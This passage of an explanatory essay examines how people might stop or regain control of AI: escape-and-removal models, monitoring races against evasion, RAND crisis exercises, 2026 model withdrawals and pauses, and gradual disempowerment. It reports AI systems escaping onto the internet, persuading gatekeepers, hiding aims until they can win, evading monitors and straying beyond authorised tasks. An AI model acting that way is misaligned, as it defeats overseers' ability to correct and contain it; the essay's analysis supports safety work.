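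He concludes that none of the existing options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together in advance and concentrate on prevention. His pessimism applies to global measures that one country could take at short notice. He deliberately leaves out cutting the power to particular data centres, and says that local measures would probably be better when people know where the AI is. The findings are therefore a strong argument for acting before an AI has spread everywhere, and are much less discouraging about stopping one that is still in a few known places.

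### Hardening infrastructure in advance

People can also make infrastructure harder to attack before any AI escapes. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, RAND's Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that even a superintelligence would have to obey the laws of physics and mathematics, so engineers can build defences on those limits. They give the example of two people who encrypt a message with a truly random key that is as long as the message, kept secret and used only once. No amount of computation would let an AI read it.

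An AI might instead persuade someone to give it the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater would make this harder by requiring several people to approve important actions. If an AI had a 10% chance of persuading each of three people independently, it would have a one in a thousand chance of persuading all three, and anyone who refused could report the attempt. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want attacks to require more resources, take longer and be easier to detect, but they don't expect perfect containment.

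Yudkowsky has long doubted that people could confine a superintelligence. In informal experiments, he played a confined AI and sometimes persuaded a human gatekeeper, by text alone, to release him. The three approvals are also much weaker if one story would deceive all three people. If they all believe the same forged order from their director, the AI's chance could be close to 10% again.

Known safeguards have failed against human attackers too. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment even though the equipment wasn't connected to the internet. Even if the mathematics behind a safeguard is perfect, people still have to install it correctly and follow the rules every day. Protecting every power station would also do little good if an AI could attack the water supply instead, or threaten to release a disease unless people obeyed it. An AI that discovered new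 science might attack in ways nobody had prepared for.

Even so, hardening has an advantage over measures that depend on one developer, because a secure power grid is harder to attack whether the attacker is an escaped model, a modified open-weight model or a hostile government. Barnett and colleagues also recommend automatic cut-offs in systems such as stock markets and power grids, to keep a failure in one part from spreading.

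Good enough defences could even keep an AI from gaining a unilateral DSA. But replacing equipment and retraining staff can take years. If takeoff lasts only months, most of this work has to be finished before takeoff begins, when the danger will seem least urgent to the companies and governments that have to pay for the defences.

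## Stopping AI when many systems compete and society depends on them

In the distributed scenario, no AI is strong enough to win alone, so people should find it easier to stop any particular one. Its developer, governments, rival developers and the AIs they all use can act against it. Its customers can move to a competitor's model while engineers look for the fault. But people will have to do this many times. If they have a 99% chance of correcting any one incident, their chance of correcting all of a hundred independent incidents is about 37%. They would have better odds with a single harder incident that they had an 80% chance of correcting.

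Missing one incident is not necessarily a disaster if no AI can take over alone. The danger is that uncorrected AIs gain power faster than people can take it back. Whether this happens depends largely on how much people learn from early incidents.

### Learning from warning shots

Carlsmith expects the first warning shots to come from fairly weak systems. These are easier to correct, and they are more likely to be caught misbehaving because they are worse at predicting what people will notice. Researchers may also deliberately provoke such behaviour in settings they are confident they can control. He would rather see these incidents early, when they do less damage and leave more time to work on the cause.

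An incident can also start what he calls a corrective feedback loop, in which people's response changes how they build and use the next systems. He finds it plausible that people would contain a series of increasingly serious failures, such as AIs stealing money or seizing infrastructure. A frightening enough failure might lead to worldwide bans that would otherwise seem impossible. He points out that countries have built and used fewer nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and that people have avoided cloning humans. These precedents are encouraging, but companies give up very little profit by not cloning humans, whereas they already earn a great deal of money from AI.

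Carlsmith doesn't think warning shots will necessarily be enough. People may correct the behaviour they saw and leave the fault that caused it. For example, if a developer penalises a model for lying, the model may learn to avoid only the lies the developer would detect. More capable systems may also hide their aims until they can win, so warning shots could become rarer even if alignment has not improved.

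Even if everyone recognises the danger, some developers may carry on because they think the risk is smaller or the reward is worth it, which puts pressure on the cautious ones. In a joint statement reproduced by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, signatories including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence write that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI progress. This pressure is stronger in the distributed scenario. A company with a two-year lead could stop for six months to find a fault and still be ahead, but one of five evenly matched companies that did the same would fall behind.

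Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, it began to get attention at the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. The problem was still getting worse when he wrote in 2021. He acknowledges that harm from AI could be more immediate, more direct and easier to attribute, which would make people more likely to act. But AI developers may have far less than a century to respond.

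### When escapes keep happening

If AIs keep escaping, people have to keep removing them. With a single escape, the number of copies falls as long as people remove them at a rate *m* greater than the rate *r* at which they multiply. If *e* new copies also escape each day, the number at large, *N*, changes at a rate of *e* + (*r* − *m*)*N*. When *m* is greater than *r*, it eventually settles at:

*N* = *e* / (*m* − *r*)

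Suppose one new copy escapes each day and copies double every 10 days, so *r* is about 0.069 per day.

| Share of copies that people remove each day | Copies eventually at large | Time to get halfway there from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 12 | 9 days |
| 10% | 33 | 23 days |
| 8% | 94 | 65 days |
| 7% | About 1,460 | Nearly 3 years |
| 6% | No limit | – |

The number of copies at large never settles at zero while escapes continue. Preventing half the escapes halves the level at which it settles, but near the threshold, a small change in the removal rate has a very large effect. Removing 8% of copies a day instead of 10% nearly triples that level. At 7%, the number might climb for years before people realised how high it would go.

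Learning can change these rates in either direction. People might improve their methods and raise removal from 8% to 10% a day. But if newer AIs spread faster and double every 8 days, removing 10% a day leaves about 75 copies at large instead of 33, and removing 8% a day no longer limits the number of copies.

Different AIs will also spread at different rates. If nine kinds of AI double in number every 10 days and another doubles every 6, removing 10% of each kind a day stops the nine from growing, but the faster kind still doubles about every 45 days. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them builds an AI that spreads this fast. Escaped AIs might slow each other down by competing for the same machines, but the owners would still not regain control of those machines.

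### A race between monitoring and evasion

An AI can make later correction harder without escaping. If its developer uses it to build the next AI, it can pass its faults on. In 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a mathematical model of this process. The model divides the work that AIs do in building new AI into cooperative and uncooperative work. Uncooperative work is behaviour that a good enough later audit would flag and that tends to cause more such behaviour in successor systems.

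A much simpler version shows the basic mechanism. Suppose a share *k* of cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative successors, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Uncooperative work otherwise reproduces itself as well as cooperative work does, and developers catch and fix a share *f* of all the uncooperative work in each generation. The uncooperative share, *q*, then settles where:

*q* = (1 − *f*)(*q* + *k*(1 − *q*))

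If leakage is 5% and developers fix nothing, *q* eventually reaches 100%, because faults keep leaking in and none are removed. If developers fix 15% in each generation, *q* settles at about 22%. Fixing 30% brings it down to about 10%, and fixing half to about 5%.

In EleutherAI's full model, the share that developers fix changes over time as humans and cooperative AIs improve the monitoring, uncooperative AIs find ways to evade it, and automation keeps creating new kinds of behaviour to monitor. In the central case, uncooperative work starts at 5% of the total and settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, but admits that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Uncooperative work passes 10% in the central case about 1.4 years after AI starts contributing as much to AI development as humans do, if automation keeps growing at the assumed pace.

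The model holds safety effort constant relative to AI development, so it leaves out the feedback loop that Carlsmith describes. But it gives a rough idea of how strong the response would have to be. In the central case, the uncooperative share stays below 10% with either about three times as much monitoring or fixes to known problems that are about six times as fast. Even extremely fast fixes leave about 8% uncooperative, because developers can fix only the problems they have noticed.

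EleutherAI also ran the model with many different assumptions to see whether early misbehaviour would predict the outcome. The uncooperative share stayed low in 35% of all runs. It stayed low in 60% of the runs where observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's by the time AI contributed as much as humans, and in 29% of the others. A good record is therefore mildly reassuring, but for every run in which the share stayed low, there was another with almost the same observable behaviour in which it did not.

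*Can we build an early warning system for loss of control* puts little weight on these numbers as forecasts, partly because a 3–4% increase in how well uncooperative work reproduces itself would turn the model's central case into a complete takeover. The model also assumes that all misbehaviour can spread to successor systems, which isn't true today. If only a tenth of it can, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5%. The model is more useful for identifying what researchers should measure, above all leakage and how well bad behaviour passes from one generation of AI to the next.

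### Working out which system to stop

People can't shut down the right AI until they know which one is responsible. RAND explored this problem in four crisis exercises in 2025, described by Smith and colleagues in an account RAND published that October. The fifty participants were 17 current or former American officials and 33 analysts. In groups of 11 to 14, they played the president's senior national security advisers for two hours.

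In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the advisers learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through systems around the world and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

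The participants' advice in the first half depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess could ruin the response. Participants also identified some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

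They also doubted that the government could shut down the affected machines. It lacked a clear picture of which systems were most vulnerable, and it would need help from the companies that made and ran them, some of them foreign. Some participants suggested building physical off-switches into the machines, since an AI that controlled a machine's software might disable a software switch. Others raised concerns about security and civil rights. In two of the exercises, the groups couldn't agree on what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

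The exercises suggest what officials would lack in a crisis. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the scenario, and wanted a detailed plan, backup systems and a private channel to China in place beforehand. The exercises are no evidence that such an attack is likely, because RAND decided in advance what the AI would do and how far it would spread.

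Attribution would probably be harder in the distributed scenario than in the single-system one, because many states, companies and criminal groups would have an AI capable of the attack. Tracing and disclosing real incidents has already been slow. Hugging Face had locked out the July agents a week before OpenAI realised that they were its own. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the Australian government says OpenAI took 84 days to notify it of a breach of the national health-care system. An AI whose copies doubled every 10 days could grow from one copy to more than 300 in that time.

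### What people lose by switching systems off

Even when people know which AI to stop, shutting it down may be too expensive. The more society depends on an AI, the more evidence of danger people need to justify a shutdown. Suppose an AI might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion, and shutting it down now would certainly prevent this. If the shutdown costs $1 billion, it is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is above 0.1%. If banks, hospitals and shipping companies rely on the AI so heavily that the shutdown costs $200 billion, the chance has to be above 20%. An AI that hides its aims can probably keep people's estimate below 20% for much longer than below 0.1%.

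Backups reduce the harm from shutting AI down, and the RAND participants wanted them for finance, food and health care. But a backup is expensive to maintain and looks wasteful when nobody needs it. A company that keeps trained staff ready to take over from its AI has higher costs than a competitor that doesn't. Having several AI suppliers is cheaper and works well if only one supplier's model is faulty, but it fails if the replacement has the same fault.

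The problem is more serious when AIs defend people against other AIs. In the earlier example, A has a strength of 50, humans have 40, and B, C and D add 20 each to the human side. If people find a fault in B, they can switch it off and still outmatch A by 80 to 50. If B, C and D all have the fault and people switch off all three, A can beat them by 50 to 40. To prevent this, they would have to stop A at the same time or replace the other three first. Some of the RAND participants faced a version of this choice. They thought defending against AI attacks would probably require AI, so they wanted a plan for continuing to develop it during the crisis.

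Oversight creates a similar dependence. If OpenAI began to distrust the AI that monitors its agents, switching off the monitor would leave the agents unwatched. The company could pause the agents as well, but it would lose their work, which might include looking for the fault in the monitor. It can still pause everything as long as people can do without that work for a few weeks.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

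In June 2026, the American government forced Anthropic to take two leading models offline. The company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an order received at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, from using either model. The company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a message about once a minute, and his access ended at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the order.

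The government was worried about misuse, and nobody had claimed that the models were seeking power. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

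The episode is good evidence that a developer can quickly withdraw a model that runs on known computers and doesn't resist, even if it has a huge number of users. But persuading the developer may take longer than the technical work. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic says it supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process based on technical facts.

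The government's legal authority was also uncertain. The government used export controls and published neither the order nor its reasons, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the claim that remote access to a model counts as an export is novel. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In a crisis, a developer that fought such an order in court might keep a dangerous model running for days or weeks.

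Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it. Even so, the British MP Alistair Carns complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British companies were testing and hospitals were piloting (CXM, 2026). The consultancy Gartner advised businesses to list every process the withdrawal affected, and to pause any that wouldn't work with a replacement that was weaker or behaved differently. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had used for three years would be a much harder decision.

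Defenders also got their access back first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to American organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure. Bove puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The exception was sensible for a model that people might misuse, but it would have put a misaligned model back where it could do the most damage.

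Competition limited what the withdrawal could achieve. Anthropic found that other models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had identified in the Amazon report. Anthropic had an interest in showing this, but if the finding is right, taking its models offline removed very little of the ability that had worried the government. To remove that ability, the government would have had to stop several companies at once, including at least one outside its jurisdiction.

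No government could have withdrawn an open-weight model in the same way. Once people have downloaded the weights, their copies will keep working even if the developer deletes its own and stops offering the model. Governments could still order cloud companies not to run it, which would matter for the largest models because they need data-centre hardware, but would do much less against a model as small as Qwen3.6-27B. Copies of an open-weight model are already on computers its developer doesn't control, an advantage that an escaped model would have to gain for itself. This also protects users from losing a model because a foreign government objects to it. British hospitals might reasonably want that protection, but they would have to give up the possibility of a recall.

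### What changed after the July attack

The July attack on Hugging Face was a clear warning shot, so what followed is a test of whether such incidents lead to correction.

OpenAI had already paused a model on a smaller scale. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, explains that a model trained for long tasks had misbehaved during internal use in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon considered it a good sign that the company had taken down a popular system even though this somewhat slowed its own progress. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that this was good news but thought it was a bad sign that it counted as such. He warned that repeatedly patching marginal issues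 without dealing with the underlying problem was like sitting on a time bomb.

The response to the Hugging Face attack was much larger. In August, OpenAI slowed model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. TheZvi specified that the pause covered the largest runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI had also begun rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities.

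By the end of September, OpenAI was monitoring all its training runs and had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing power from training to safety. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said in an interview that the known escapes came from the same few models and flawed testing procedures in May and June, and that the company had dropped those procedures. But the same day, OpenAI disclosed that agents had again reached the internet without permission, for the first time since it took preventive measures. Newsroom America reported that the company had just paused training of its latest models and was reviewing records of agent activity back to January. The new escape suggests that the first changes had not fixed everything, although OpenAI responded by stopping again.

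It is hard to tell whether this response is as strong as EleutherAI's model requires. Another five percentage points of OpenAI's computing resources would nearly triple the share used for safety work if that share was previously 3%, but would increase it by only half if it was 10%. Some of the extra resources will also go to research unrelated to monitoring.

In late September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model fell short in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. The feedback loop worked as Carlsmith hoped, since OpenAI found the problem before release and gave up revenue because of it. Yet OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In those seven weeks or so, it may have corrected the fault or only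 trained away the behaviour that the tests had caught, and passing the same tests wouldn't show which.

In November OpenAI published a fuller description of its safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools, and accepts that isolated computing environments alone can't contain its most capable models. Other developers could also apply this lesson, which is more general than a fix for one message board.

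OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost its position by being cautious so far. Its best public model was level with Anthropic's on Epoch's index in October, about two months after OpenAI announced the slowdown. This may mean that a leading company can pause for longer than its executives think without falling behind. It may also mean the pause was too narrow to delay the models OpenAI was about to release.

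Governments responded as well. On 29 September, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what to check. The July attack was only one of several reasons for governments to act that year, so it is difficult to say how much of their response it caused.

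Carlsmith would consider an agreement among rivals more promising than a change at one company, because it reduces the advantage of continuing while others stop. But these commitments are voluntary, and a company that found its auditor too strict could presumably withdraw. All six companies are also American, so the accord puts no auditor inside the Chinese laboratory that makes Kimi, and no later agreement can recall the weights that laboratory has already released.

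## Losing control when no AI attempts a takeover

After the July attack, OpenAI could see what it had to correct because its agents had plainly done something wrong. People might also lose control without any such incident. Several writers describe a future in which people keep handing power to AI, for reasons that look sensible each time. No AI would have to escape, plot or resist being switched off. Much of the influence AI gained this way would not count as power-seeking, because people would have intended it.

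### Getting what is easy to measure

Christiano's *What failure looks like* ends with influence-seeking AIs that stop cooperating in a crisis, but its first scenario doesn't need such AIs. If you want Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is little use for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because you can't quickly measure whether you have helped. Machine learning greatly strengthens persuasion that trial and error can improve, but Christiano expects it to do much less for help that requires understanding.

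Society already relies on measurable substitutes for what people want, such as profits and crime statistics. AI would pursue these substitutes much harder. A police force that aims to reduce reported crime can prevent crimes, but it can also discourage complaints and hide its failures. Investors might try to do good with their profits but end up with advisers who merely convince them they are succeeding. For a while, people would notice such problems and improve the measures. Eventually this work would become too complicated for them, so they would give it to AI too, which would need a measurable target for that work.

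Christiano doubts there would be any moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would get richer for a time, and the damage would look much like ordinary lobbying or corruption. Some states might slow down, but they would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. He still considers this a failure of alignment, because people in this scenario never learned to make AIs try to do what their users want.

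### Production that nobody steers

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks humans could lose control even if particular AIs are fairly well aligned. His essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes processes that continue no matter who carries out each step. He compares them to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member. Critch suspects that aligning or shutting down one AI or one company would likewise leave the larger process running.

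In his main story, companies adopt software that does most of a manager's job, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other, until together they can supply their own materials, buildings, robots and electricity. Goods become so cheap that nobody can prove in court that consumers are harmed. Much later, the companies use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

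Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves to keep up. Every version ends the same way, because competition to produce faster drives them all. In the bank version, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract more business, so the strict countries relax theirs. Some people ask their governments to shut the companies down, but that would require a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them, so the governments don't do it.

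A series of reasonable choices could lead to people losing control, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose ten companies deliver a country's food, and competition keeps the price of a delivery close to what it costs the automated companies.

| What happens | Cost per delivery with AI in charge | Cost with human managers |
|---|---|---|
| One company lets an AI choose its suppliers, routes and prices, and the other nine copy it | $90 | $100 |
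| Boards stop reviewing the AIs' decisions, because waiting for approval loses contracts | $85 | $100 |
| Companies stop training managers, and the experienced ones retire | $85 | $120 |
| Farms and warehouses automate too, and deal only with customers that can renegotiate every minute | $80 | $150 |

A company that went back to human managers at the start would lose $10 on every delivery. By the end it would lose $70 on each and soon go bankrupt. If all ten companies went back together, they could raise their prices and survive, but food deliveries would cost 11% more at the start and 88% more at the end. A foreign company that stayed automated could also undercut them. The government could keep it out, but the country would then be poorer than its neighbours and less able to pay for its defence. If so few trained managers remained that the companies couldn't deliver enough food at any price,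 even a worldwide agreement to go back would leave people hungry for a while.

### The economy, culture and the state

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this kind of argument from companies to society as a whole. They think institutions serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because institutions can't function without human work and thought. Kulveit's summary, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), attributes most of this to the second reason. Once AI can do the same work better, that reason disappears, and people's deliberate efforts to steer institutions become weaker too.

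In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and workers have received about 60% of that output for over a century. The economy produces what people want largely because they earn money by working and then spend it. If AI replaces workers, much less money will reach them unless governments redistribute it. Companies and workers may also stop investing in human skills before AI has taken over a task, which makes the replacement harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of power, in which people stay rich but have less and less say over what the economy does, from an absolute loss, in which AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, so people struggle to meet basic needs. Owning shares may not protect people enough. The paper cites the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and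 still lost power to entrepreneurs.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Until now ideas have needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes on the paper, calls this a great point. If AIs also create and spread ideas, a harmful ideology could flourish without healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023, as a small early example. News stories and social media posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

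States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even a dictator's subjects have some leverage. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect. Automated police and soldiers might also never refuse an order, and could break up protests before they grew. Oil wealth doesn't always make governments less accountable. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still needs its citizens for almost everything except that revenue.

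The paper argues that the influence these institutions have on each other can do harm as easily as it can restrain them. For example, a company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising. Even a good remedy may only move the problem. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can afford to live, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs them.

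### Sudden collapse or steady decline

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" risks from "accumulative" ones. Decisive risks are abrupt, large-scale events, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually make society less able to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. In her example, set in 2040, years of AI-driven manipulation, surveillance, hacking and unemployment have left people poor and distrustful. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

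Her scenario also needs no AI that wants power, but people would get repeated warnings that something needed correcting, because it contains many visible failures and allows for partial recoveries along the way. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, by contrast, the economy may be booming and public services may work better than ever. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) blurs the difference. It defines gradual loss of control by the triggering event, as Kasirzadeh does, but its example, people losing their jobs until they can't afford to live, needs no trigger.

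Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. This is good evidence that shocks spread, but much weaker evidence that the world couldn't recover from them. She proposes that separate bodies monitor different parts of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She also proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI.

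### What there would be to switch off

In the food example, any of the ten companies could switch its AI off in an afternoon. But its customers would move to the other nine, and AI would control as much of the food supply as before. Switching off helps only if nearly every company does it, keeps its AI off, and still has people who can do the work.

That makes shutdown depend more on agreement than on technology. Suppose ten countries agree to put people back in charge, and each has a 95% chance of keeping its promise in any given year. The chance that all ten keep it is about 60% for one year and 8% for five. In practice the chance might be lower, because each country that left would give the others a reason to leave.

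Containment may be more realistic, through limits on what AIs can decide or own. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade a rule the more it costs them. If only some countries adopt the rules, the strongest economies may end up being those whose citizens have the least power.

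Acting early would be much easier, but the evidence would be weaker. Speaking on AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. He thought it would then be too late to go back, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, most of them AIs, would oppose it. In Critch's version with the banks, human opposition is enough to prevent a reversal, since many people depend on the automated companies to survive.

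### Whether aligned AIs would prevent it

Christiano found Critch's ending implausible if the AIs were aligned. In the discussion under the essay, he asked why an AI running a company for its shareholders would end up giving them nothing. An aligned AI could explain to the board where things were heading and ask for its help. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them for its owners as it had to build factories. To Christiano, an AI that keeps its owners happy day to day while drifting from what they really want is a central example of misalignment.

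Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. In his account, the AI at first checks its decisions with the board regularly. This slows the company down, so the board tells the AI to stop checking. The AI warns that its decisions will then reflect the board's wishes less well, but the board insists. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement. He added that if each of a million decisions preserved 99.99% of what the owners wanted, practically nothing would be left. That is true only if the errors accumulate, and a well-aligned AI would presumably report the drift and help correct it.

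They also disagreed about how much it costs to look after people. Christiano imagined an economy whose owners reinvest 99% of their income on average, and one owner who reinvests only 95%. He estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the reinvestment rate, the fall is closer to a third. Either way, the loss is small compared with the growth. But Critch's boards are worried about speed. If human checks halved a company's growth rate, it would grow only 100-fold in the same period and lose 99% of its share. Christiano can reply that a properly aligned AI wouldn't need constant checks, because it could act quickly and still hand over the proceeds when its owners asked.

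Carl Shulman, who took Christiano's side, thought governments would step in. By his figures, the United States, its allies and China made up over 40% of the world economy and an even larger share of the AI and computing industries. He argued that they were few enough to bargain with each other and had the power to make everyone else slow down. Aligned advisers would warn these countries' leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. Shulman thought the problem was more like avoiding nuclear war, which the great powers have managed so far, than like climate change. He conceded that this could change if small companies or countries caught up with the great powers before anyone stopped them.

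Critch gave at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over. By 2024, as Kulveit and colleagues quote him, he put the chance of extinction through gradually giving up control at 50%.

Christiano and Shulman make the stronger case about extinction, since it is hard to see why AIs that honestly serve their users would let them all die without warning them. Their argument is less reassuring about people surviving but losing power. An AI aligned with a food company's shareholders will protect the shareholders, but the managers it replaced may own no shares and have no AI of comparable ability. So even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted, the result could still be the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which most people live comfortably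 but decide very little.

### Whether people would resist

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for treating technology as the main force in history and people as passive, and for describing feedback loops that only ever make things worse. Jedlička expects organised opposition, political conflict and differences between countries to slow, divert or even reverse the process. People also act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. In the same way, the expectation that AI will take control could cause upheaval long before AI is able to do so. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity" and doesn't claim that it would be peaceful. He thinks some of the most serious disruption could come from it, as well as from the technology itself.

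The accounts Jedlička criticises do mention resistance. In Kasirzadeh's, citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence law and public opinion, while states with powerful AI could make it harder for people to organise. This answer is most convincing late in the process. Food-delivery managers can seriously threaten companies by striking while the companies need them, but not after they have retired. The opposition Jedlička expects would therefore be strongest early on, when people have the most leverage, although that is also when they have the least visible reason to use it.

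Another critique, *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues rely on today's institutions being aligned enough for people to correct them, and that the rest of their argument needs re-examining if they aren't. Kulveit and colleagues say in a footnote that they claim only some degree of alignment, which AI threatens to weaken. If institutions already serve people badly, people have less to lose, but they also have fewer means of stopping the decline.

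A related complaint is that none of this is new, since companies already break laws and a few people already hold most of the power, with little help from AI. One defender of the argument replied that technologies for processing information and predicting people's behaviour have long helped to turn money into influence, and was willing to describe gradual disempowerment as a continuation of that trend. The defender added that David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, would put more emphasis on what changes once humans become redundant.

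### Whether loss of control requires a DSA

In a fully automated economy, AIs might well have a collective decisive strategic advantage (DSA), since they would run the factories, banks and armies. But people could lose control years earlier, and the AIs might never use their advantage. Carlsmith's correlation DSAs come closest to describing this kind of loss of control because they require no common plan, though they still require AIs to seek power.

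A commenter on Carlsmith's essay about first critical tries argued that humans could lose meaningful control without any AI, or group of AIs, gaining a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). The commenter thought the most likely near-term failure would begin with more capable AI favouring arrangements that leave people out, and that any DSA would come later as a consequence. Another reader asked whether any group of people has the kind of control that everyone fears losing. This reader noted that no government today can stop all AI research worldwide, so it might be more accurate to talk about failing to gain control. The commenter partly agreed, and suggested that people lose control when it becomes far more expensive, or impossible, to ensure the things they care about.

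That description fits the food companies well. The cost of returning to human managers rises from $10 to $70 per delivery, though none of the AIs becomes better able to win a fight. Someone looking only for a DSA would miss this change. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that might detect it, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AIs make, how much money AIs spend without supervision, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. EleutherAI's model covers uncooperative AI and leaves out gradual disempowerment, but EleutherAI also expects the handover of control to be a long process that people have to manage continuously.

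Whether the AIs have a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) matters again when people try to take back power. If the AIs accept being switched off, people only have to agree among themselves and bear the losses. But if enough of the AIs are misaligned and could take over together, an agreement to switch them all off might finally give them a reason to try.
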